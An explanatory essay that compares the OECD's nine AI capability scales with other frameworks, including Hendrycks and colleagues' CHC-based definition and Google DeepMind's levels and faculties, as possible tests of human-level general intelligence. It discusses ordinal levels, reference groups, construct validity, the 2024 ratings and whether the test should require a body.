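# Graded capability scales as a test of human-level general intelligence in AI

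## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with the broad competence of a human, unlike a program that only plays chess or filters spam. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Researchers still have not agreed on a definition of AGI or a test for it. One way to build a test is to divide human competence into a few broad abilities, such as language and vision, write a graded scale for each with human performance at or near the top, and judge how far up each scale AI has come.

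The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA school tests, published a set of such scales in June 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine human abilities, with five levels for each. Level 5 describes AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a chapter of that publication, presents level 5 on all the scales as "a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the indicators are a beta version, open to comment and revision. The publication also gives the idea little space, and its executive summary, which is about work, education and public understanding of AI, does not mention AGI.

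Governments want a scale like this because they hear large claims about AI and have no good way to check them. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. That autumn Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). A minister who hears all three cannot tell whether they disagree about what AI can do or about what "AGI" means.

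The OECD offers its scales as a tool for checking such claims independently. The European Union's AI Act requires regular monitoring of what AI can do, and raw test scores are hard for non-specialists to interpret. New models also quickly surpass existing tests, whereas human abilities stay roughly fixed, so a scale that ends at human performance should last longer. Where AI remains short of level 5, officials can weigh fears about AGI against evidence. Much of the scales' practical use does not depend on an overall verdict. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) has since mapped the indicators to occupations to show which jobs are more exposed to language systems and which to robots. It uses each scale separately, so it would be just as useful without the claim about general intelligence.

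Four other frameworks either make a similar attempt or supply something that the OECD's scales lack:

- In "Levels of AGI", from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems by how well they perform next to skilled adults and over how wide a range of tasks.
- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, score a system from 0% to 100% across ten domains of human cognition, which they take from the psychology of intelligence testing.
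- In a later framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues propose to test systems and people on the same tasks and to place each system within the spread of human scores on ten mental faculties.
- ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a set of test questions that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate on 18 scales according to how much each question demands of whoever answers it.

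### The basic terms

The OECD uses "ability" for what humans can do, such as a child's reading, and "capability" for what AI can do, such as turning a page of print into a correct summary. Having two words makes it harder to confuse the claim that a machine gets the same results as a person with the claim that it gets them in the same way.

A task is a particular piece of work, such as phoning a restaurant to book a table for six. Even this small task draws on several abilities: language, some social sense, and memory for the date and the number of guests. The OECD builds on abilities because there are only a few basic ones, whereas a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks. That is too many for anyone to survey, and each task may mix skills that AI affects quite differently. However, an assessor cannot observe an ability directly and has to infer it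 from tasks. A task-based benchmark stays closer to what the assessor sees, because it is a fixed set of tasks and the result is the share that a system gets right.

A capability scale is an ordered set of levels that describes how far AI has come in one broad ability. Language schools do the same for students when they sort them into levels from beginner to fluent and describe what a student at each level can do. The top level of a capability scale usually means that AI matches the human ability.

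Most such scales are ordinal, which means that the levels have an order but no known distance between them. Places in a race are also ordinal, since the runner in second place could have finished a tenth of a second or ten minutes after the winner. The OECD orders its levels by difficulty but does not measure the gaps between them. Reaching level 4 of 5 therefore does not mean that an AI is 80% of the way to human performance, and the last step could be longer than the first three together.

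A profile is the list of ratings, one per scale, like a school report with a mark for each subject. A profile is jagged when some ratings are high and others are low, as when a pupil gets top marks in history but fails mathematics. AI systems tend to have jagged profiles, and the OECD expects that to continue as the technology advances.

"Human level" means little until an assessor states the human reference group, which is the people AI is compared with. A person who swims a kilometre in 25 minutes is fast compared with a random sample of adults but slow compared with members of a swimming club. The frameworks use different reference groups. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to a well-educated adult, Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who finished upper secondary school, and the OECD acknowledges that some of its scales refer to average people and others to experts.

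The last term, construct validity, is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is said to measure. If a girl who has just moved to the country gets a low mark on an arithmetic test made of long word problems, the mark may reflect her reading more than her arithmetic. When a test mismeasures an AI system, the mark is often too high. If the questions and answers were in the system's training data, a high mark may show only recall. Burnell and colleagues list both faults, tests that fail to isolate the ability in question and contaminated data, as reasons a result may misstate what a system can generally do.

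### What counts as general intelligence

Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI was once a term for technical papers and that its meaning has shifted. Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions or near-definitions, from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, to the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. The differences that matter most for judging capability scales are in how definitions treat range, economic value and learning.

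Most of the frameworks define AGI by the range of tasks a machine can do. Legg and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in this sense, to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The OECD's version also includes social abilities. Morris and colleagues object that the definition is ambiguous about "what tasks?" and "which people?". A set of scales is in effect one answer to both questions, since the choice of scales determines the tasks and the description of the top level determines which people the machine has to match.

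OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economists already know how to measure economic value, which is an advantage of this definition. Morris and colleagues object that some things people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price, and that a capable system may earn nothing for years because of legal or social obstacles. No single person could do most of the jobs in an economy, so the definition requires a wider range of abilities than any one person has. But a system could meet it and still fail completely at the remaining work. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score concerns human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI, and does not directly predict automation.

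François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, meaning how efficiently a system learns rather than what it can already do. An assessor has to account for what the system had built in at the start, how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks are from anything it had met before. If two people start with the same knowledge and come to play chess equally well, one after fifty hours of practice and the other after five thousand, Chollet would credit the first with more intelligence. He does not present this as the one true definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the tests built on it use a specific class of abstract puzzle, and may end up measuring a knack for those puzzles instead.

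This third view is the hardest to reconcile with capability scales, because a level normally records the skill a system has reached but not the practice it took to get there. Some frameworks include a scale for learning, but even then a follower of Chollet can infer rather little about a system's intelligence from a high rating on the other scales.

### Five steps from scales to a verdict

Whichever definition its designers prefer, a framework of this kind reaches a verdict in five steps:

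1. Choose the scales.
2. Define the levels of each scale.
3. Rate AI systems on each scale.
4. Combine the ratings.
5. Infer from the combined result whether AI has general intelligence.

To see how much each step affects the answer, suppose a ministry wants to know whether AI has reached human level, and its officials build the smallest framework they can.

The test uses scales for conversation, planning and handling objects. Including the third rules out every system without a body before any testing, however clever the system is. Without that scale, a chatbot could pass.

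Next, the officials write five levels for each scale. On the conversation scale, level 1 means giving stock replies to expected questions, level 3 means keeping up with everyday talk on one subject, and level 5 means conversing as well as an average adult, including hints and jokes. If level 5 instead meant conversing as well as a professional negotiator, the same machine would get a lower rating.

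They then rate a chatbot and a household robot, giving each the highest level whose description it mostly and reliably meets. They add a row for the state of the art, which is the best rating any system has reached on each scale.

| | Conversation | Planning | Handling objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Household robot | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| State of the art | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 |

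No machine has the profile in the bottom row, which is like a decathlon score assembled from the results of ten specialists, one for each event. This matters for the real proposal because the OECD's ratings also describe the general state of the art, and ratings on different scales may come from different systems.

The officials need a rule for combining the ratings. Under an all-scales rule that requires level 5 on every scale, nothing in the table passes, and strength in conversation cannot make up for weakness in handling objects. The OECD's proposal has this form. Under an averaging rule, strengths can offset weaknesses. With a pass mark of 4, the state of the art passes at 4.3, but both of the machines that actually exist fail. Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the officials have no grounds to assume because their scales are ordinal.

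Suppose that some years later a single machine reaches level 5 on all three scales. It passes under either rule, but to conclude anything about general intelligence from the three ratings, the officials must assume that conversation, planning and handling objects together cover what the term means, and that the ratings have construct validity. A critic could reject the first assumption because none of the scales covers learning, such as learning a new card game from a friend's explanation. The critic might also accept every rating but define general intelligence differently. Someone who uses the definition in OpenAI's charter would want to know which jobs the machine can do better than people, and someone who agrees with Chollet would ask how many hours of practice it needed before it could pick up a cup.

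## How the OECD's nine scales work

The OECD spent five years developing its nine scales, with help from more than 50 outside experts. The scales come from its education research centre, where Stuart Elliott leads a project on AI and the future of skills. On the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, the team asks which human capabilities AI and robots will find too difficult over the next few decades, and what education would help most people develop them. These questions are about jobs and schools, and the team can address them without defining AGI.

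The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1 Capabilities and Assessments* (2021) set out to develop a programme for assessing AI and robots. In a second volume, the OECD explored three ways of doing so, beginning with tests from education because it had tested 15-year-olds through PISA for two decades. Tests written for people rely on abilities that people have in common. A teenager who does well in a reading test can almost certainly also hold a conversation and pour a glass of water, but a machine with the same score may be unable to do either. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* notes that ChatGPT can outperform most students on PISA, and asks whether AI could also manage a classroom of rowdy children or place a tile on a roof. The OECD now values human tests mainly as inspiration for new AI tests. Its long-term aim is "a PISA for AI", and the scales are meant to help decide what those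 tests should cover.

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales. Different specialists wrote different scales, with three people writing the one for language and Elena Messina alone writing the one for manipulation (handling objects). In late 2024, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the work. Some considered whether the whole framework was comprehensive, and others checked individual scales in their own area. The OECD published the beta version on 3 June 2025 and promised a full version once it had collected comments and worked out a system for updates. The companion OECD technical report also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the team left out of the beta.

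### What a level contains

The OECD chose five levels mainly so that people outside AI research could follow the scales. It orders the levels by how hard they are for machines, which can be quite different from how hard they are for people. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, financial accounting is a typical level 1 task and household work a typical level 4 task, even though many people who can tidy a kitchen couldn't manage a company's accounts. Computers have kept precise records for decades, but a machine in an unfamiliar kitchen has to handle things it has never encountered.

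Level 1 of each scale covers problems that AI researchers solved long ago, such as finding web pages by keyword. Level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between mark the main steps from one to the other. The OECD wants a system to move up only when it can do something new, not when it does the same thing more accurately. A level 1 vision system may be almost perfect at a single task, such as reading postcodes on envelopes, as long as conditions stay the same. To reach level 2, it has to cope with changes in lighting or camera position.

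A machine can therefore far outperform people and still have a low rating. The OECD calls such a machine "quantitatively superhuman", meaning faster or more accurate at something people can also do. The current scales have no level for a "qualitatively superhuman" machine, which would do something people cannot do at all, although the OECD may extend the scales later.

Most of the scales combine several dimensions. The social interaction scale has seven, including whether the system has a body, what it remembers of earlier encounters and how well it handles emotions. Each level describes how far a system should have come on these dimensions. Real systems advance unevenly, so the OECD's rule is that a system must "consistently and reliably" possess most aspects of a level's description.

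Two cases from the published ratings show how the rule works. The experts placed large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language. The models were poor at analytical reasoning, could not keep learning as they were used, and tended to hallucinate, or state false information as fact. But they had most of the other qualities of level 3, so the experts gave them a 3. In vision, a few systems had some level 4 capabilities but did not perform reliably enough, so the rating stayed at 3.

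The rule causes a difficulty at level 5, which stands for all aspects of the human ability. If a system needs to match only most aspects of a level's description, it could be rated 5 while still lacking some of them. The levels are also not fully consistent across scales. The OECD acknowledges, for instance, that its experts put the solution to hallucination at different levels on different scales, and that a later version may need to harmonise them.

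### The language scale from bottom to top

The language scale has six dimensions. Three are how well the system deals with meaning (including grammar and style), which forms of language it can handle (such as text and speech), and how many languages it covers. The other three are its knowledge, reasoning and ability to learn. All six become more demanding as the levels rise.

In an invented example, a tenant writes to her landlord's office, "Lovely, the heating's off again." The levels are the OECD's.

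At level 1, a system matches keywords. It would spot the word "heating" in a tenant's message and reply with the office's page about radiators. It knows nothing about the world and does not reason. It works with text in only one language and changes only when somebody rewrites its rules.

A level 2 system can produce grammatical sentences, so it could write the tenant a proper reply. It might still thank her for her kind words, because its knowledge comes from a single body of text and its analysis is basic. It handles two forms of language, in the languages with the most material. Its developers have to retrain it, and may have to redesign it, to improve it. The OECD puts Apple's assistant Siri at the low end of this level.

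By level 3, the system reliably understands the meaning of text. It would understand, for example, that the heating has failed again. It draws on many bodies of text, shows some logic and some social reasoning, and works in a variety of languages, even where the training data is modest. Its developers can improve it by fine-tuning, which is extra training on selected material after the main training. Typical tasks are scoring essays and sorting texts into categories.

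Level 4 adds context, and its typical task is dialogue. A system at this level could read the message in light of the tenant's two earlier complaints and the fact that it is January. It has knowledge on the scale of the whole web, handles every form of language, and covers a very diverse set of languages, including some with little written material. It also learns continuously, so a major new version does not require a significant redesign.

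At level 5, the system also detects the sarcasm in "Lovely". It captures style, tone and humour, and combines them with critical thinking and up-to-date knowledge of the world. It can quickly learn any language from a small amount of data, and it keeps learning without stopping for retraining. The OECD tentatively judges that teachers need level 5 language skills to adapt their lessons to pupils with different needs.

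Learning is one of the six dimensions, so a model that writes well but stops learning when its training ends falls short of level 4 in that respect. The same limitation also counts against it on the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, where level 4 requires a system to learn step by step through contact with the world.

### The manipulation scale

The language scale rises mostly by adding new abilities, while the levels of the manipulation scale differ largely in how much people have to arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. In the OECD's description, a level 1 robot can take cereal boxes from positions it was taught in advance and put them into cases, but it will usually fail if a box is in the wrong place. A level 2 robot can pick up toy blocks from anywhere within a certain area of a table and drop them into a container, but it still has difficulty with slippery and elastic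 things.

A level 3 robot can set a table for a meal. It can pick out objects from among others and handle shiny or delicate ones, though it may still struggle to turn an object quickly in its grip. At level 4, it can unload a dishwasher, where some items hide others and each has to go in a particular place. It works to a tight schedule but less efficiently than a person, and it may need someone to confirm what it is doing. At the top level, it can help a person dress and carry out search and rescue. It works in any environment with the precision and speed of a skilled human, understands its own limits and refuses tasks beyond them.

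The OECD says that manipulation systems are far from human equivalence but will still affect jobs wherever firms can standardise objects and surroundings. A factory can standardise its parts and keep its floor clear, so an arm at level 2 on this scale may do work there that would take a level 4 robot in someone's home.

### The ratings of November 2024

The OECD's published ratings describe the best systems of November 2024, almost two years before the claims about GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show what AI can do now. The table gives all nine ratings, with the systems the OECD names and the main obstacles it saw to a higher rating.

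| Scale | Level | Leading systems | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | LLMs such as GPT-4o | Weak analytical reasoning; hallucination |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot AIBO | GPT-4o: no body or sense of identity; AIBO: very basic problem solving |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems for planning and checking | Need for problems in formal or technical terms |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | No intentions of its own; little self-assessment |
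| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced LLMs | Difficulty with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs and related generative AI | No step-by-step learning from contact with the world |
| Vision | 3 | The best computer vision systems | Large changes in lighting or objects; no improvement from self-feedback |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories | Clutter, movement and varied objects |
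| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots; industrial automation | Unreliable at multi-step tasks and at working with people |

Metacognition, in the fifth row, is thinking about one's own thinking, such as knowing how sure to be of an answer. Robotic intelligence, in the last row, is the ability to coordinate sight, movement, language and planning to act independently in the world.

No single kind of system leads on all the scales. The creativity rating comes from AlphaZero, a Google program that cannot write text but learned board games by playing against itself and found strategies that surprised people. The OECD's experts typically placed LLMs at level 2 for creativity because they thought the output stayed too close to the human writing the models had learned from.

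Symbolic AI, an older kind of program that works through explicit rules and logic, received the highest ratings for problem solving. Such a program can plan deliveries better than any dispatcher, but only after someone has translated the depots and vans into formal terms. Level 3 requires systems that can start from a description in everyday language. LLMs could do that, but their reasoning from it was brittle. The OECD rated how they communicated at level 3 and the kinds of problems they could handle at about level 1, and its account of the project puts them at level 1 overall on this scale.

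A profile for LLMs alone would therefore have been 3 on the language scale and on the knowledge, learning and memory scale, 2 on social interaction, metacognition and creativity, and 1 on problem solving. The published ratings for creativity and problem solving are higher because other kinds of system did better on them.

Even systems with the same rating on the same scale can differ greatly. GPT-4o and AIBO, a robot pet, were both rated level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o had a strong memory for what people told it but no body and little perception of the people it was dealing with. AIBO had a body and some basic perception but was worse at working out what to do in a social situation. Someone choosing a companion for an elderly father would need to know much more than their shared rating.

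The ratings also came early in the development of "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The OECD's experts considered a preview of one such model, o1, which OpenAI released in late 2024, and judged that it was still too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. They left later, stronger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, to the next edition, which the OECD planned for early 2026.

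### Why every rating is a 2 or a 3

AI is unlikely to have progressed equally far in conversation, sight and the handling of objects, even though its ratings on the scales are similar. The OECD explains the similarity as "an indirect consequence" of how it built the scales. The experts described the main steps from the past to a future in which AI reproduces the whole ability. They put the steps that AI had already taken on the lower levels and the remaining ones on the upper levels. Levels 4 and 5 generally describe what AI still could not do consistently and reliably when they were writing, so the systems of the day were bound to be rated near the middle.

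A piano teacher does much the same when she draws up a five-step plan for a new pupil. She puts the pieces the girl can already play on the lower steps and the ones she has yet to learn on the upper steps. The girl therefore starts somewhere in the middle, whether she is almost a beginner or nearly ready for a conservatoire. Six months later, her position on the plan will show how far she has progressed, provided the teacher hasn't rewritten it.

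A minister can therefore learn little from the first set of ratings about how far AI was from human level in 2024. Experts drawing up the scales in 2015 might well have rated that year's AI at 2 or 3 too. A 3 for language and a 2 for manipulation also do not show that AI was further ahead in language, because the gap depends partly on where two separate groups of authors drew the lines between levels. The OECD itself expects many researchers to disagree with how it assigned capabilities to levels. The written descriptions are more informative than the numbers, because a reader who has never seen the scale can understand a description such as "Cannot reliably handle fragile objects in a cluttered room".

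Still, the method would not have given every ability a middling rating. If the OECD had written a scale for playing chess, it would have found no steps left between the best programs and human performance, and would have had to give AI the top level. On each of the nine scales, the experts believed that important steps remained. The ratings are therefore evidence about AI in 2024, though they rest on the judgment of one group of experts and do not show how large the remaining steps were.

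### The OECD's case for the scales as a measure of AGI

The OECD becomes more confident about the idea of a benchmark over the course of its publication, and the conclusion calls the comparison with human abilities "a clear measure" of progress towards AGI. The OECD has three main reasons for thinking the scales suit this purpose.

The scales should outlast ordinary AI tests because human abilities are stable. People will be about as good at recognising faces or comforting a friend in 2035 as they are today. If AGI means matching people, the target stays the same, and ratings from different years remain comparable.

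This is a good argument for keeping the top level fixed, but it is weaker for the lower levels, some of which refer to the technology of the time. Level 3 for language mentions fine-tuning, and level 3 for knowledge mentions "distributed representations", which are how neural networks store information as patterns across many numbers. A future system might match the performance of those levels with quite different methods, and the experts would then have to ignore part of the description or rewrite it. If they rewrote it, a change in a rating could reflect the new wording as much as progress in AI.

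The OECD also argues that separate scales make uneven progress visible. LLMs had very wide factual knowledge while their formal reasoning was still limited, and a single overall score could have hidden the difference. Nine ratings let an official see which abilities are holding AI back. The OECD expects even hypothetical AGI systems to be uneven, but its scales could show only part of that unevenness. A system at level 5 on every scale would appear equally advanced in every ability, even if it were slightly better than people at handling objects and a thousand times better at recalling facts. The extension the OECD has considered would not show those differences either, because it covers things people can't do, and people can handle objects and recall facts.

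The remaining reason is that policy makers would not have to interpret test results themselves. The OECD gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a widely used AI test. Few people outside the field could say whether that score means AI is ready for use throughout the economy. Readers need no such expertise to understand "can unload a dishwasher but is slower than a person". The OECD also contrasts its descriptions with the highest grade in the "Levels of AGI" framework of Morris and colleagues, a system that "outperforms 100% of humans". It considers that grade abstract and difficult to measure in practice.

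The descriptions are easier to read than a test score, but somebody still has to interpret the evidence. Under this framework, the OECD's experts do that before the minister sees the result, so the minister has to trust the panel instead of understanding the tests. Level 5 is also hard to measure in practice, like the grade that the OECD criticises. The OECD looked for existing tests and found none that comprehensively covered manipulation at levels 4 or 5, and no comprehensive test of creativity at any level. If a company claimed that its robot had reached level 5 for manipulation, the OECD could explain clearly what the claim meant but would have no ready-made test to check it.

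## Which abilities get a scale and which are left out

The OECD wanted its scales to cover the full range of abilities that people use at work. It took broad categories from human psychology, such as reasoning, language, social interaction and the control of movement. But it also had to use the evidence that AI researchers had collected, and they work in separate fields with their own problems and tests. The final nine scales reflect both the psychological categories and the divisions within AI research.

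The OECD has a scale for vision but none for hearing, though a psychologist would probably treat both as kinds of perception. Computer vision is a large field with hundreds of well-studied tasks, and the vision scale could draw on a sample of 120 applications from a database of more than 600. The language scale covers speech, but none of the level descriptions mentions recognising a tune or working out where a siren is coming from.

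Some of the scales overlap. Robotic intelligence requires a system to coordinate the full range of human abilities, and social interaction includes parts of language, problem solving and physical presence. A system that is poor at language is therefore likely to score lower on several scales. The OECD plans to address these overlaps in later versions and to add further capabilities.

### Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

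Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory draws on more than a century of test results, and almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

The theory's main tool is factor analysis, a statistical method for finding how many separate abilities a set of tests measures. Suppose a psychologist gives a thousand adults four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, mentally rotating shapes, and predicting how a folded sheet of paper will look when opened. She then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.64, as do the two shape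 tests, but each verbal test correlates with each shape test at only 0.32.

This pattern suggests two underlying abilities, or factors, one verbal and one spatial. The psychologist models each person's score on a test as

score = loading × factor + remainder

The loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor. The remainder is everything else that affected the score, such as luck or a knack for that particular test. If the scores are in standard units and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests of the same factor equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 fit the example, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For two tests of different factors, the product also includes the correlation between the factors. If that is 0.5, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, as observed.

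The two factors are correlated, so a more general ability may underlie both. CHC theory arranges human abilities in such layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as scanning a complicated picture, at the bottom.

The method can only find abilities that the tests draw on, so tests without any singing will not reveal a talent for singing. It also depends on differences between people. Nearly every adult knows that a ball still exists after it rolls under the sofa, so a test of that knowledge would produce no factor, even though a machine might fail it. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory "the most empirically validated model of human cognition", but they refer readers to published criticism of it. Kevin McGrew, who has written extensively on the theory, is one of their co-authors.

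Four of the ten domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving unfamiliar problems. Three more concern memory. Working memory holds information while a person uses it, for example to reverse a list of numbers. Long-term memory storage keeps new information, such as a grocery list mentioned yesterday, and long-term memory retrieval is the ability to recall stored knowledge quickly and without making things up. The other three are visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

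Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests for machines, and some of the tasks go beyond what people can do unaided. One task is to produce a short video of someone typing on a keyboard, which very few well-educated adults could do without a camera. A system could therefore lose marks on a test of human-level ability for failing at something most people can't do either.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

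Burnell and colleagues used a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models of the mind and studies of patients. Studies of patients can reveal divisions between abilities that test scores from healthy people might miss. For instance, some people with amnesia have trouble learning new facts but still improve at a skill through practice, so the framework lists memory for skills separately from memory for facts.

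It has eight basic faculties:

- **Perception** is taking in and interpreting sights, sounds and text.
- **Generation** is producing text, speech, movements and computer commands, as well as internal thoughts.
- **Attention** is focusing on what matters while staying alert to unexpected changes.
- **Learning** is acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory** is storing and retrieving information over time, and also discarding what is out of date.
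- **Reasoning** is drawing valid conclusions, with or without certainty.
- **Metacognition** is knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions** keep behaviour directed at a goal, for example by planning or by suppressing a habit.

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones. Social cognition includes reading other people's feelings and intentions, cooperating, negotiating and deceiving.

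Burnell and colleagues propose to test AI systems in three stages:

1. Give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, come in several formats and vary in how hard people find them. They should be kept private, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
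3. Work out, for each faculty, what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

A system that scores below the median person on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One that scores above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each. At the 99th percentile on all ten, it would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

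The framework is a plan for testing and does not yet include results for any real system. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google DeepMind announced the framework in March 2026, it also launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, to build the missing tests. The list of faculties is still a hypothesis. There are good theoretical reasons to think each one matters for real-world work, but researchers still have to show how much.

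### The three lists compared

In the table, "own" means that an ability has a scale, domain or faculty to itself.

| Ability | OECD | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Own | Own for reading and writing; speech under hearing | Under perception and generation |
| Factual knowledge | Shared with learning and memory | Own | Under memory |
| Mathematics | Under problem solving | Own | Under reasoning and problem solving |
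| Reasoning and problem solving | Own | Own | Two faculties |
| Planning | Under problem solving | Under reasoning | Under executive functions |
| Working memory | Under knowledge, learning and memory | Own | Under executive functions |
| Storing new memories | Under knowledge, learning and memory | Own | Under learning and memory |
| Attention | None | Under reasoning and working memory | Own |
| Metacognition | Own | Only the avoidance of false recall | Own |
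| Vision | Own | Own | Under perception |
| Hearing | Speech only, under language | Own | Under perception |
| Speed | Only within some level descriptions | Own | Separate measurement |
| Social interaction | Own | Spread over knowledge, reasoning and vision | Own |
| Creativity | Own | Only fluency of ideas, under retrieval | Only related abilities, such as flexible thinking |
| Handling objects | Own | None | Motor control, under generation |
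| Acting independently in the physical world | Own | None | None |

A weak ability is easier to overlook when it shares a scale with others. Long-term memory storage is an important example because an AI system that forgets everything between conversations can compensate by rereading its earlier notes each time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this weakness to amnesia and think the workaround fails on jobs that build up days or weeks of information. They score memory storage as a separate domain, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got zero on it. A system with the same weakness could still reach level 3 on the OECD's scale for knowledge, learning and memory, and a reader would have to know the level descriptions to see why it got no higher.

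Social skill is easier to overlook in the work of Hendrycks and colleagues because they spread parts of it across other abilities. They count some kinds of empathy as common sense, place the recognition of facial expressions under vision, and test reasoning about other minds with questions such as whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy. A system could pass all of these tests and still be very bad at calming an angry customer. The OECD's social scale includes harder cases, such as deciding when to interrupt a group.

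The frameworks also differ on creativity. Burnell and colleagues note that people often define a creative product as new and good, but that "good" is subjective and varies between fields. They also suggest that novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They therefore prefer to measure the abilities behind creativity, such as producing many different ideas. The OECD acknowledges that researchers have defined human creativity in at least a hundred ways, but gives it a scale because people often assume that machines can't be creative. A separate scale at least defines what would count as evidence against that assumption, though the rating on it will be less reliable than one on a scale with good tests.

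Speed depends on computer hardware and network connections as well as on thinking, so Burnell and colleagues do not make it one of their ten faculties, although they want evaluators to measure it across all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a domain of its own, with tests such as drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. A very capable but slow system would fall short of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI but could still have an excellent profile on Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties.

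### Whether the test should require a body

Suppose the OECD's experts rate a household robot with an expressive face and two arms at level 5 for language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition, and knowledge, learning and memory, but only at level 3 for vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The robot can comfort a grieving widower, help him contest a will and lay his table, but it cannot reliably unload his dishwasher and sometimes fails to recognise things in a dim room.

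Under the OECD's proposal, the robot is not at human level, because three of its nine ratings fall short. Requiring all nine ratings to be high enough is stricter than the OECD's own definition of AGI, which does not mention physical abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't score manual dexterity, so clumsy hands wouldn't lower a robot's total. Poor eyesight would, because visual processing makes up a tenth of the score and some of the memory and speed tests also use images. A robot with poor eyesight would probably miss the 100% they require for AGI. With better eyesight, it could reach 100% even without arms, provided it also passed the other tests, including those of hearing and speed.

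Under the framework of Burnell and colleagues, the robot could pass or fail, because the framework does not specify how to calculate the score for each faculty. Motor control is only one part of generation, and vision is only one part of perception. If evaluators averaged the results within each faculty, excellent writing could make up for clumsy hands and excellent hearing for weak sight, and the robot might beat the median person on all ten faculties. If evaluators instead required a minimum standard for every part of a faculty, the robot would fail.

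One argument for including physical skill is that it involves a good deal of thinking. The OECD's manipulation scale covers perception and planning as well as movement. A person folding a fitted sheet has to feel where the corners are, predict how the cloth will fall and change the plan when it slips. A machine that can explain the procedure but can't carry it out may lack some understanding as well as dexterity. Another argument is practical, since a care home could not hand its work over to a "human-level" machine that couldn't help residents dress.

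Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A woman paralysed in a car accident can no longer fold a sheet, but most people would not consider her less intelligent than before. If physical skill counted, fitting a robot with a better hand could also raise its rating for general intelligence, with no change to its software.

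Requiring AGI to have a body could also mislead governments about risk. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI able to run sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or banks could arrive before AGI. A government that didn't take advanced AI seriously until robots could dress patients would act far too late. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

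The stronger case is for rating the thinking behind physical skill separately from the robot hardware. Assessors can test much of that thinking without a robot, for example by having a system control a simulated arm. Hendrycks and colleagues already include a question about which way to move a zip to close a suitcase. A rating for real robots would then show whether the machinery was good enough for physical work.

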